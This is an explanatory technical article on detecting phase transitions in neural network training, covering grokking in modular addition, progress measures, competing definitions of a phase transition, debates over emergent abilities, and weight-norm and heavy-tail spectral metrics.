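# Detecting phase transitions in neural network training with task-agnostic measures

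## Training phases and the modular addition example

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training is the procedure that adjusts them. Many networks improve unevenly during training. They go through phases, intervals in which the network changes in one characteristic way, and a capability may appear only after a long stretch with no visible improvement in performance. Researchers want to know when these phases occur, partly to understand how networks learn, and partly because a developer who knew that an unwanted capability was forming might be able to steer training away from it.

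The 2026 conference paper *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* points out that the most reliable methods for dating training phases start from an explanation of how the network does its task. For most networks, nobody has such an explanation. The alternative is to compute a single number from the network at many points in training, using the same method for any task, and infer the phases from how that number changes. Modular addition, a small arithmetic task, is convenient for comparing the two approaches because researchers have worked out in detail how networks solve it. They can use that explanation to date the phases, then check whether the cruder number gives the same dates.

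### What happens during training

The network combines an input with its weights, which are the adjustable numbers, through a series of layers and produces one score, the logit, for each possible answer. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong those probabilities are. It is close to zero when the right answer's probability is close to one, and it grows as that probability falls. With 113 possible answers, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of about 4.7.

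In a training step, the computer calculates the loss on some examples, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times. An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. In the running example, every step uses all of them, so each step is one epoch.

A network can reach a low loss on its training examples either by learning a rule or by storing the answers. To tell which it has done, researchers compute loss and accuracy separately on part of the data that they never use to adjust the weights. Papers call this part the test set or the validation set.

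Each training step overwrites the weights, so studying how they change requires saving copies, called checkpoints, during training. Calculating a measure at each checkpoint gives a curve of that measure over training. A run is one complete training process, and its seed fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can reach the same capability at different times.

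### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 113, 100 plus 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind language models, on this task. The training set held about 3,800 (30%) of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the rest were held out. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 is next to 6. Training also included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step and so favours solutions with small weights.

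The network soon got every training pair right, but its held-out accuracy stayed low for thousands of steps. After around 10,000 steps, held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalization is called grokking, a name from Power, Burda and colleagues' *Grokking* (2022). In their most dramatic case, division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, while held-out accuracy took close to a million steps to reach that level.

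Grokking occurs only under fairly specific conditions. When Nanda and colleagues put 60% or more of the pairs in the training set, the network generalized immediately, and with 10% or 20% it did not generalize within 40,000 steps. Their networks also failed to grok without weight decay or some other regularization (a pressure towards simpler solutions), although the division example of Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Language-model training differs from this setting in dataset size, weight decay and how often data is repeated. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find no study showing that the quantitative results carry over to language models.

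### The algorithm inside the network

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the trained network and found that it adds by rotation. It represents the numbers 0 to 112 as angles on a circle, and adds *b* to *a* by starting at the angle for *a* and turning by the angle for *b*. It does this on several circles at once, each with a different frequency $k$. On each circle, the angle from one number to the next is $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$.

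The calculation has three stages. The input layer converts $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of their angles. The middle layers multiply these together to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle, using identities from school trigonometry. If $\alpha$ is the angle for $a$ and $\beta$ the angle for $b$, one such identity is

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

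The output layer then computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every candidate answer $c$. This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.

With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores eliminates it. The main network used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) out of a possible 56. The researchers found them using the standard technique for splitting a pattern into waves of different frequencies, which is what "Fourier" in the method's name refers to.

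The network relies on five key frequencies. Its weights look periodic, which could mislead on its own, but deletion experiments give better evidence. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, because the other components slightly interfere with the output.

### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the three phases

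The same deletions work on any earlier checkpoint, so they can be used to follow the algorithm as it forms. *Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except the key frequencies and a constant. It falls when the rotation algorithm can solve the task by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorized answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five has little effect on them. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memorization and rises as it comes to rely on rotation.

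Both are progress measures, numbers that track the growth of a particular mechanism. The idea goes back to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), a study of how networks learn parity problems during long periods without apparent progress. Nanda and colleagues used their two measures to divide training into three phases, after which the network is stable.

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
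|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat and low | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

(A circuit, in this literature, is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation.)

The middle row matters most because the network builds the whole mechanism it will later use during those 8,000 steps, while the two ordinary loss curves show no sign of this. Held-out performance jumps afterwards, during cleanup. By then the rotation circuit already works, but leftovers of the memorized solution interfere with it on unseen pairs. Rotation needs smaller weights than memorization, so weight decay gradually removes the leftovers, and the held-out loss falls sharply. Dating the learning of addition by held-out accuracy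 alone would therefore place it thousands of steps too late.

Later theoretical work by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) supports the general picture. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* studies a simpler two-layer network, without the transformer's attention mechanism, and also finds that training has three stages, driven by competition between lowering the loss and shrinking the weights. The network first memorizes, then goes through two stages of generalization.

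Progress measures date these phases well because each one isolates a single cause, and the deletion tests give independent evidence that it is the right one. The two measures can also be checked against each other, since one should rise as the other falls. The boundaries are still approximate, because the curves bend gradually and researchers disagree about which feature of such a curve should count as the transition. But the boundaries at 1,400 and 9,400 are tied to a known mechanism, and no such mechanism is known for most training runs.

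### When the mechanism is unknown

Computing restricted loss requires a list of key frequencies, which comes from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four other seeds and found a different set of three or four key frequencies each time. All five runs finished memorizing by around step 1,400, but the later phase boundaries fell at different times. Each run therefore needs its own analysis, which can only be done after training ends. Barez and colleagues report that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it backwards to saved checkpoints. This works for studying past transitions but has not yet been shown to give warning of future ones, and Nanda and colleagues say that their measures give no way to predict *when* the jump will come.

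A different task needs a different measure. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis of modular addition to other mathematical operations, notes that the Fourier transform is specific to modular addition. Even a successfully adapted measure may give little advance warning. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted restricted loss to parity matching, where the network must decide whether two integers are both even or both odd. Their version began to fall only about 50 epochs before the held-out loss did, at the end of a plateau that lasted thousands of epochs.

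For most networks of practical interest, nobody knows what mechanism to look for. Nanda and colleagues thought that larger models would probably need task-independent measures, because their own analysis took a great deal of manual effort and their measures were specific to one algorithmic task.

### What makes a measure task-agnostic

A task-agnostic measure is a single number that comes from a network by a recipe that does not depend on how the network solves its task. The recipe can start from any of three sources:

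- the **weights**, for example the sum of their squares;
- the **representations**, meaning the intermediate values that the layers produce for given inputs, for example the number of directions in which those values mostly vary;
- the **outputs**, for example how evenly the network spreads its probability over the possible answers.

In practice, a measure counts as task-agnostic if a programmer could write the code for it before anyone had studied how the network works, then run it unchanged on a network trained for another task. Most candidate measures clearly pass or fail this test, but a few are less obvious.

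Validation accuracy counts as task-agnostic because it requires the right answers for held-out examples but no theory of how the network finds them. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz et al., 2026) draws the line in the same place. It groups a network's representations by the correct label, uses no other structure of the task, and describes the resulting measures as both task-relevant and task-agnostic. Whether a measure needs labels is a separate question, mainly of cost. A computer can generate the labels for modular addition, but labels for other tasks can be expensive or undefined. Measuring how evenly a network spreads its probability requires no labels. Validation accuracy is a poor signal of circuit formation because it stays near chance throughout that phase, but it is a useful baseline. *Tracking Training Phases* uses it as one, applying the same phase-finding procedure (a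 hidden Markov model) to validation accuracy as to its 53 task-agnostic measures.

A Fourier-sparsity score is not task-agnostic, because choosing to measure frequencies requires already knowing how the network adds. Nanda and colleagues took the strength of each frequency in the weights and computed the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality that is near 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and near 1 when a few dominate. This score needs no list of key frequencies, and it rises sharply during cleanup. The Gini coefficient of the raw weights would be task-agnostic. The Fourier-sparsity score is also not a robust sign of generalization, even on this one task. For the input layer, networks that generalized under weight decay scored between 0.55 and 0.80. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also reached held-out accuracies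 of around 99.6% or better, but scored only 0.19 to 0.26.

The same objection applies to a variant of excluded loss that Nanda and colleagues describe as model-independent. This variant deletes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest resulting loss. It doesn't require analysing the finished network, so in principle it could be computed during training, but using it still means assuming that the network learns a Fourier solution.

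The sum of the squared weights is the one measure in Nanda and colleagues' study that is clearly task-agnostic. It fell smoothly during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, and they report that each phase corresponded to an inflection point in the overall size of the weights. Someone who already knew when the phases occurred could therefore see them in a measure that doesn't involve trigonometry.

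On the parity matching task, Lin and Wang briefly raised or lowered weight decay at different points on the plateau and recorded how much earlier or later the network then generalized. In one example run, changes made early on shifted the time of generalization in no consistent order. Starting around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, more weight decay consistently led to earlier generalization and less led to later generalization. Something in the network had reorganized while held-out accuracy was still at chance. Yet across 30 runs, the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau, and its changes were almost uncorrelated with the reorganization (median correlation −0.03). The sum of squared weights is equally easy to compute on both tasks, but the size of the weights tracked the hidden change only in modular addition.

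## What counts as a phase transition during training

In Lin and Wang's parity experiments, the network reorganized while its held-out accuracy was still at chance. Whether that was a phase transition depends on what the term means, and papers on neural networks use it in at least four ways. It can mean a lasting change in performance, a change in the mechanism inside the network, a shift in the weights that are most probable given the data, or a boundary between training settings that produce different kinds of network. Each meaning requires different evidence, and the last two do not describe events in a training run.

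### A lasting change in performance

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, define a phase transition as a period of training that contains an inflection in the loss, provided that the network does not later return to chance performance. An inflection is a point where a curve starts to bend the other way. When the loss leaves a plateau, it falls faster and faster, then slows as it nears its new level. The inflection is the step where the loss falls fastest. Identifying a phase transition therefore requires a loss curve and enough further training to show that the improvement lasts.

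Hu and colleagues count both the early drop in training loss and the later drop in held-out loss during grokking as phase transitions. For contrast, they trained an image classifier 40 times on CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs in 100 categories, and it learned smoothly, with little difference between seeds. Their hidden Markov model still divided those runs into several states, so a change of state in such a model is not enough to establish a transition in performance.

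The definition sets no minimum steepness, so a gentle S-shaped improvement spread over half of training qualifies just as a sudden drop does. Real loss curves are also noisy, and every wobble adds inflections, so anyone applying the definition has to decide how much to smooth the curve first. In grokking, the delay between memorization and generalization can be long or almost absent on the same task. Hu and colleagues greatly reduced it by adding normalization layers and making a few other changes that stabilize training.

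### A change of mechanism

A network can also change how it computes its answers without immediately affecting its performance, as Nanda and colleagues' network did during circuit formation. To establish a transition of this kind, researchers have to identify an internal component, determine when it appears, and delete it to show that the network uses it.

Requiring a new mechanism is a demanding standard for a phase transition. It also means judging how much a network must change before it has a new mechanism rather than a better version of its old one. This is easy in modular addition, because storing answers and adding angles have little in common. It may be harder when a language model slowly gets better at grammar.

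### A shift in the Bayesian posterior

Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights at a time. Bayesian learning instead gives a probability to every possible setting. It starts from a prior distribution and raises the probability of settings that fit the data, which produces the posterior distribution. As the amount of data grows, most of the posterior probability can move from one region of weight space to another. In singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks, this move is defined as a phase transition. It happens because the penalty for a poor fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that number. Most of the probability can therefore be on a simple but slightly inaccurate solution when data is scarce, then move to a more accurate and more complex one as data is added.

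Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared this kind of transition with what happens in a training run. Their network takes six inputs, of which only one at a time is non-zero, compresses them into two numbers and tries to reconstruct the original six:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b).$$

Here $W$ is a matrix with two rows and six columns, $b$ is a list of six offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W$ is an arrow in a plane and represents one input. The important solutions are regular polygons. In a pentagon, five arrows point in evenly spaced directions and the network ignores the sixth input, while a hexagon represents all six inputs. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048 against 0.069), but it constrains three more parameters, so it is more complex.

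Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for different numbers of examples $n$ and counted the polygons. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between $n=600$ and $n=700$, close to the theoretical prediction of about 600. They then trained the network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples and looked for *dynamical transitions*, in which a run leaves one critical point and then arrives near another. A critical point is a setting of the weights where the loss has zero slope. Training slows down near it, which shows up as a plateau in the loss. The runs moved between various four-sided arrangements, and some then moved to a pentagon. The researchers saw none go from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon is more probable under the posterior at 1,000 examples.

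Either kind of transition can occur without the other, partly because the posterior changes with the number of examples, $n$, while training changes the weights at each step. In these runs $n$ was 1,000 throughout, so the posterior stayed the same as the number of steps increased. A second reason is that training moves the weights a little at a time, so it can fail to reach a better region that is far away or behind a barrier of high loss. A region's posterior probability doesn't depend on whether training can reach it. Chen and colleagues note that the move from pentagon to hexagon may still occur in training, with a low probability at each step. Language-model developers mostly train on fresh data, so the number of examples increases with the number of steps, but the loss barriers remain.

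Chen and colleagues conclude that dynamical and Bayesian transitions need not accompany each other, but they propose a weaker, one-way link. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis holds that when a training run moves from one phase to another, a Bayesian transition exists between the same two phases. Their analysis supports this for most of the dynamical transitions they observed and is inconclusive for two. The evidence is encouraging but narrow, since it comes from one tiny network, and in one set of experiments they deliberately started the runs near a high-loss solution to make transitions easier to see. Interpreting the local learning coefficient, a complexity measure that a later section covers, requires some such link, because the theory connecting the coefficient to phase transitions is about the posterior.

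### A border between training settings

Hyperparameters are settings that a person chooses before training, such as the size of the network. In Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025), *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, a phase is a region on a map of these settings. The map has two axes, with names borrowed from physics. *Load* is the amount of data relative to the size of the network, and *temperature* is how noisy the training process is. A taxonomy that Yang and colleagues published in 2021 divides the map into five phases:

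| Phase | Training loss | Sharpness | Connectivity | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: underfitted and undersized | high | high | negative | not used |
| II: underfitted | high | high | positive | not used |
| III: undersized | low | low | negative | not used |
| IV-A: generalizing | low | low | near zero | high |
| IV-B: overfitted | low | low | near zero | low |

Sharpness measures how strongly the loss curves around the final weights, and is computed from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Connectivity compares the loss along a path between two trained networks with the loss at its ends. A negative value means a barrier of high loss lies between the networks, and a positive value means the loss is lower along the path than at its ends, which suggests poor training. The last column compares the outputs of networks that started from different seeds.

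The evidence for a border on this map comes from a grid of about 2,500 networks, which Schürholt and colleagues trained in 12 collections. Ten collections contain image classifiers, one contains 264 GPT-2-type language models, and one contains 420 networks that solve a physics equation. All five phases appeared among these networks.

A single run with fixed settings has one place on the map, so crossing a border means training another network with different settings. Two of the columns can only be filled in by comparing at least two networks. Schürholt and colleagues mention training iterations among the quantities that can drive qualitative changes, but time is not an axis of their map. High sharpness at one checkpoint therefore doesn't show when a transition happened. The same measure can still help detect transitions during training if its change from checkpoint to checkpoint follows changes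 in the network, but showing that it does requires separate evidence.

### A transition hidden by a flat loss

The definitions give different answers when a network makes internal progress that its loss does not reflect. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, using 18,544 training runs of transformers on ten algorithmic tasks. The tasks included binary addition and multiplication, breadth-first search (visiting the points of a graph in order of distance from the start) and finding the stretch of a number sequence with the largest sum. No run repeated an example, so the networks could not begin by memorizing a small training set, as they do in grokking.

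On six of the tasks, the best achievable validation loss stayed flat or fell slowly as the compute budget grew, then dropped rapidly. These losses come from separate runs, so the drop resembles a boundary between training settings. But Naidu and colleagues found the same slow and fast phases within individual runs, where the drop is a transition in performance.

Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to find out what happened before the loss dropped. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen quantity from a weighted sum of the network's internal values. For addition, one such quantity was the carry bit, the 1 that passes to the next column when two digits overflow. They trained a separate probe for each layer and sequence position on 10,000 held-out examples, and compared the results with probes on networks with random weights. The probes could predict carry bits and other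 intermediate results when the loss had barely changed. They call these *quiet features*.

A probe only shows that information is present, so they also deleted features. If a probe computes $w^{T}x+b$ from the internal values $x$, the smallest change that leaves the probe undecided is

$$x^{*} = x - \frac{w^{T}x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w.$$

They replaced $x$ with $x^{*}$ and compared the damage with the effect of removing a random direction. The table gives the difference in test accuracy, in percentage points, for the carry bit and for the next bit of the first input number:

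| Task | Carry bit | Next input bit |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | −41.2 | 0.00 |
| 32-bit addition | −50.4 | −92.7 |
| 64-bit addition | −75.1 | −6.4 |
| 16-bit multiplication | −20.3 | −0.05 |

The carry results are convincing. Breadth-first search gives a similar result, with a loss of 43.6 points when the researchers removed the list of nodes waiting to be visited. The results for the next input bit are erratic. Deleting it has no detectable effect on 16-bit addition, a very large effect at 32 bits and a small one at 64. Some of the networks may keep a second copy of that bit that the probe misses, but the deletions alone can't show whether they do.

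A network can lose 75 points of accuracy only if it already solves most of the test examples. The deletions therefore show what a successful network needs, and only the probes provide evidence that these features existed during the plateau. Together, the deletions and probes support the claim that parts of the eventual mechanism formed before performance improved, but they do not show that the whole mechanism had formed by then.

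Under Hu and colleagues' definition, the transition happens when the loss drops. Under a definition based on mechanism, it begins earlier and has no single date, because the features for different output positions formed at different times, generally starting with the early positions. Naidu and colleagues did not sample from the posterior, so their results leave open whether a Bayesian transition lay behind any of this. A task-agnostic measure that moved in the middle of the plateau would count as a false alarm if the transition were dated by the loss, but as a success if it were dated by the probes.

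### Whether the phases are discrete

One can accept all of these results and still doubt that training has discrete phases, partly because the transitions are wide. Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic time axis, where steps 100 to 1,000 take up as much room as steps 1,000 to 10,000. This compresses late events and makes them look sudden. In the modular addition run, cleanup took a third of the first 14,000 steps, but it fills only about 4% of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. Circuit formation is wide on both scales, at 57% of the steps and about 20% of the logarithmic axis.

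The transitions are wide, but none of the four definitions requires an instantaneous change. Even the shift from pentagons to hexagons, which has a formal mathematical definition, was spread over a range of about 100 examples in Chen and colleagues' samples. The width does make any single boundary less precise. If one method places circuit formation at step 5,000 and another places it at step 3,000, both may be describing the same 8,000-step change.

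A deeper objection is that an S-shaped curve can arise whenever a skill has several components that are useful only in combination. Take a "network" with two weights, $a$ and $b$, which has to make their product equal 1 and has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so when both are small, neither learns quickly. If they start out equal, the product $s=ab$ follows

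$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(1-s).$$

This is the equation for logistic growth, which is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. With both weights starting at 0.01, the product takes about 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. The same smooth equation describes the whole process, and the plateau is the early part of the curve. Naidu and colleagues suggest something similar for their tasks, where learning some of the required subroutines may barely reduce the loss until the rest are ready.

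An S-shaped loss curve is poor evidence for a Bayesian transition. It is harder to rule out every kind of transition, because the run starts near the critical point $a=b=0$ and ends near another, which is what Chen and colleagues mean by a dynamical transition. They also point out that theorists have long known this pattern in simple linear networks, which learn their components one after another at different rates. In such cases, learning by components explains the phases and is not an alternative to them.

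The objection has more force for large networks. If thousands of skills each follow their own S-curve, some of them will be in transition at most moments, and the total may look smooth. Naidu and colleagues make the converse point, that averaging over varied data may hide abrupt changes in individual skills. Both can be true, in which case a measure computed over the whole network might detect only transitions that are unusually large or well synchronized, and one could infer little about individual skills from a smooth curve.

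The remaining objection is about how researchers score performance. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose that an answer is $L$ tokens long (a token is a word fragment or a digit), that the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and that only a perfect answer scores. Treating the tokens as independent, accuracy is roughly

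$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}.$$

For a ten-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts accuracy on the whole answer from 0.1% to 11%, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 lifts accuracy to 90%. The score appears to rise suddenly even though $p$ improves steadily. Small test sets make this worse, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.01% will usually score zero on 1,000 questions.

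Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they rescored GPT-3's existing answers to arithmetic problems by the number of wrong tokens, the sharp jumps became gradual improvements. These experiments compare models of different sizes rather than checkpoints of one run, but the same calculation applies whether $p$ rises because the model is larger or because it has trained for longer.

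It does not account for the plateaus in this section, though. Modular addition has a one-token answer, so $L$ is 1, and the curve that stays flat and then falls is the held-out loss, which decreases with any increase in the right answer's probability. Naidu and colleagues' plateaus are also in the loss. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), similarly finds that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not all. The remaining evidence it lists includes runs that differ only in their seeds but fall into two separate groups, and coarse reorganizations inside networks. Schürholt and colleagues regard the question as unsettled for large language models.

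The choice of measure matters even without a threshold. In modular addition, restricted loss and held-out loss are both continuous, but the change appears at very different points in training depending on which one is used.

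## Measures computed from weights, gradients and curvature

The task-agnostic measures that take the least compute summarize the weights in a checkpoint and need no data. Measures of gradients and curvature also need examples, because they describe how the loss or the outputs would respond to a small change in the weights. Both kinds are hard to interpret because many of them can change a lot while the network's behaviour stays the same.

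### Norms, averages and sparsity

Hu and colleagues computed 14 metrics from the weights at each checkpoint, and *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses the same set on language models. Two of the metrics are norms, which measure the overall size of the weights. For a weight matrix with entries $w_{ij}$, they are

$$L_1=\sum_{i,j}\lvert w_{ij}\rvert,\qquad L_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}^2}.$$

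The square of the L2 norm is the sum of squared weights from the modular addition example. Hu and colleagues average each norm over the network's matrices, so that they can compare networks of different depths. (Their printed formula for L2 takes the square root of each squared weight separately, which gives L1 again. The formula above is the standard one.)

| What the metrics describe | The 14 metrics |
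|---|---|
| Size and spread of the weights | L1 norm, L2 norm, L1/L2, mean, median, variance |
| Biases (constants that a layer adds to its result) | mean, median, variance |
| Effect of each layer on its input | trace, spectral norm, trace divided by spectral norm, mean and variance of the singular values |

The ratio of the weights' L1 norm to their L2 norm measures sparsity. For $n$ weights it runs from 1, when only one weight is non-zero, to $\sqrt{n}$, when all have the same size. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) give a ratio of 1 and the weights (½, ½, ½, ½) give a ratio of 2, although both sets have an L2 norm of 1. A falling ratio means the total magnitude is becoming concentrated in fewer weights.

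The mean and variance of $N$ weights are

$$\bar w=\frac1N\sum_i w_i,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(w)=\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-\bar w)^2.$$

Positive and negative weights cancel in the mean, so the mean is a poor measure of their size. When the mean is close to zero, the variance is approximately the sum of squared weights divided by $N$, so it gives mostly the same information as the L2 norm.

Hu and colleagues left out the embedding matrices, which turn each input symbol into a list of numbers, and the layer-normalization parameters, which rescale the values inside a layer. They were mainly interested in how the function the network computes changes. For modular addition this is a substantial omission, because the network uses the embedding to convert numbers into sines and cosines.

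### Singular values and heavy tails

A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions. These factors are its singular values, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and the largest is the spectral norm. The squared singular values have the same sum as the squared weights, so if the L2 norm falls, at least one singular value must fall too. If several of the 14 metrics move together, they may all reflect the same change.

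The trace of a layer's weight matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is a strange summary of the layer because it depends on the arbitrary order of the neurons. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections puts different weights on the diagonal without changing any of the network's outputs.

Effective rank estimates how many directions a layer really uses. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, computes it as

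$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

Four equal singular values give 4. The values 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 1.6, because one direction does most of the work.

The heavy-tail exponent $\alpha$ describes how common very large singular values are. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, form the matrix $X=W^{T}W/N$ for each layer, where $N$ is now the number of rows in $W$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda$ are the squared singular values divided by $N$. They then fit a power law to the upper end of the distribution:

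$$\rho(\lambda)\sim\lambda^{-\alpha}.$$

Doubling $\lambda$ divides the density by 4 if $\alpha=2$ and by 32 if $\alpha=5$, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail. According to heavy-tailed self-regularization, the theory behind this measure, a layer with $\alpha$ above 5 or 6 is close to random, one with $\alpha=2$ is ideal, and one below 2 has overfitted. The fit depends heavily on where the tail begins. Starting it too far out leaves too few eigenvalues and gives an exponent that is too high. Prakash and Martin's software picks the starting point at which the fitted curve matches the data most closely.

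### Why the weight norm moves during grokking

Hu and colleagues trained their modular addition networks with AdamW, an optimizer that uses *decoupled* weight decay, meaning that it shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Each step changes a weight $w$ according to

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta u_t-\eta\gamma w_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ is the weight decay, and $u_t$ is the direction that the optimizer computes from the gradients. They set $\eta=0.001$ and $\gamma=1$. If $u_t$ is negligible, this becomes

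$$w_{t+1}=0.999\,w_t.$$

Since $0.999^{693}\approx 0.5$, the weights and their L2 norm halve in about 693 steps, while the sum of squared weights falls to a quarter of its starting value.

The weights cannot keep halving like this throughout the plateau. Over the 8,000 steps of circuit formation, they would shrink to about one three-thousandth of their starting size, and the network could no longer assign high probability to the right answers. As the weights shrink, the training loss starts to rise, and its gradient counteracts the shrinking. AdamW also divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so even a tiny gradient produces a full-sized step if its sign stays the same. The norm therefore falls as the network loses the parts of its weights that it doesn't need for accuracy, which in modular addition are those left over from memorization.

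The weight norm usually rises before this fall. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) found that on algorithmic data the norm grows well above its initial value while the network overfits, then drops below that value when the network generalizes.

### The weight-norm account of grokking

Liu and colleagues proposed that the norm explains the delay itself. They trained networks while holding the L2 norm at a fixed value, repeated this for many values, and plotted the final losses against the norm. The training loss has an L shape. It is high when the norm is small and close to zero beyond some point. The test loss has a U shape, with its minimum near a norm $w_c$ in the middle. A network that starts with a much larger norm quickly finds weights that fit the training data, but it generalizes only after weight decay has brought the norm down to $w_c$. Starting from $w_0$, under decay alone,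 this takes

$$\text{steps}\approx\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\eta\gamma}.$$

If $w_0$ is twice $w_c$, the delay is the 693 steps from the example above. Cutting the weight decay to 0.1 makes it 6,930.

They tested this on a small network trained on 100 examples to imitate another network of the same design. When its initial weights were twice the standard size, it took the same time to fit the training data at every weight decay, but the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the decay. They also produced grokking on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits where it does not normally occur, by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the initial weights. Similar changes delayed generalization on film reviews and a molecular property, but less strongly. Holding the norm at a small value almost eliminated grokking on an algorithmic task. This is the best evidence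 for the account, because they controlled the norm instead of only measuring it.

Later work partly supports Liu and colleagues' prediction that some weight decay helps and too much prevents learning. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) varied weight decay in a 12,000-parameter network that learned addition modulo 10. Grokking occurred in 20% of runs with no decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. The paper reports ten seeds per setting, which is inconsistent with a rate of 27%. Hu and colleagues likewise found that in the runs that generalized fastest, the norm fell by an intermediate amount soon after memorization.

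But several results show that a falling norm is not necessary. A 2024 survey, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, describes a "slingshot" pattern in networks without regularization, in which the final layer's norm grows and then levels off. The survey also covers a theory in which large initial weights favour one type of solution early in training, and weight decay favours a smaller-norm solution later. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) matched the norm between conditions in an experiment, and concludes that growth in the norm is separable from the reorganization of the network's representations.

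Prakash and Martin provide the clearest counterexample. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images, with initial weights at eight times the standard scale and no weight decay, for ten million steps. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps even though the L2 norm kept increasing. It peaked at around a million steps, then fell to about 50% while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this late collapse *anti-grokking*. The heavy-tail exponent fell throughout:

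| Layer | $\alpha$ before grokking (100,000 steps) | $\alpha$ at peak test accuracy (1 million) | $\alpha$ after the collapse (10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 ± 0.7 | 3.6 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.4 |
| Second | 2.9 ± 0.7 | 2.3 ± 0.2 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |
| Average | 4.0 ± 0.6 | 2.9 ± 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |

In this experiment $\alpha$ separates the two states with poor test accuracy, but the norm does not clearly separate them because it only rises. Absolute weight entropy ($-\sum\lvert w\rvert\log\lvert w\rvert$) is also ambiguous. It fell sharply during the collapse too, although earlier work had suggested that a sharp fall signals generalization.

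The evidence for $\alpha$ is still limited. It comes from one small network, and Martin wrote the software that computes the measure. The average $\alpha$ at peak accuracy was 2.9, although the ideal value in the theory is 2. In 2025, Prakash and Martin reported that $\alpha$ dropped below 2 before and during the collapse, which would make it an early warning. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) place the drop just after test accuracy fell, but elsewhere in the paper they still call it an early warning.

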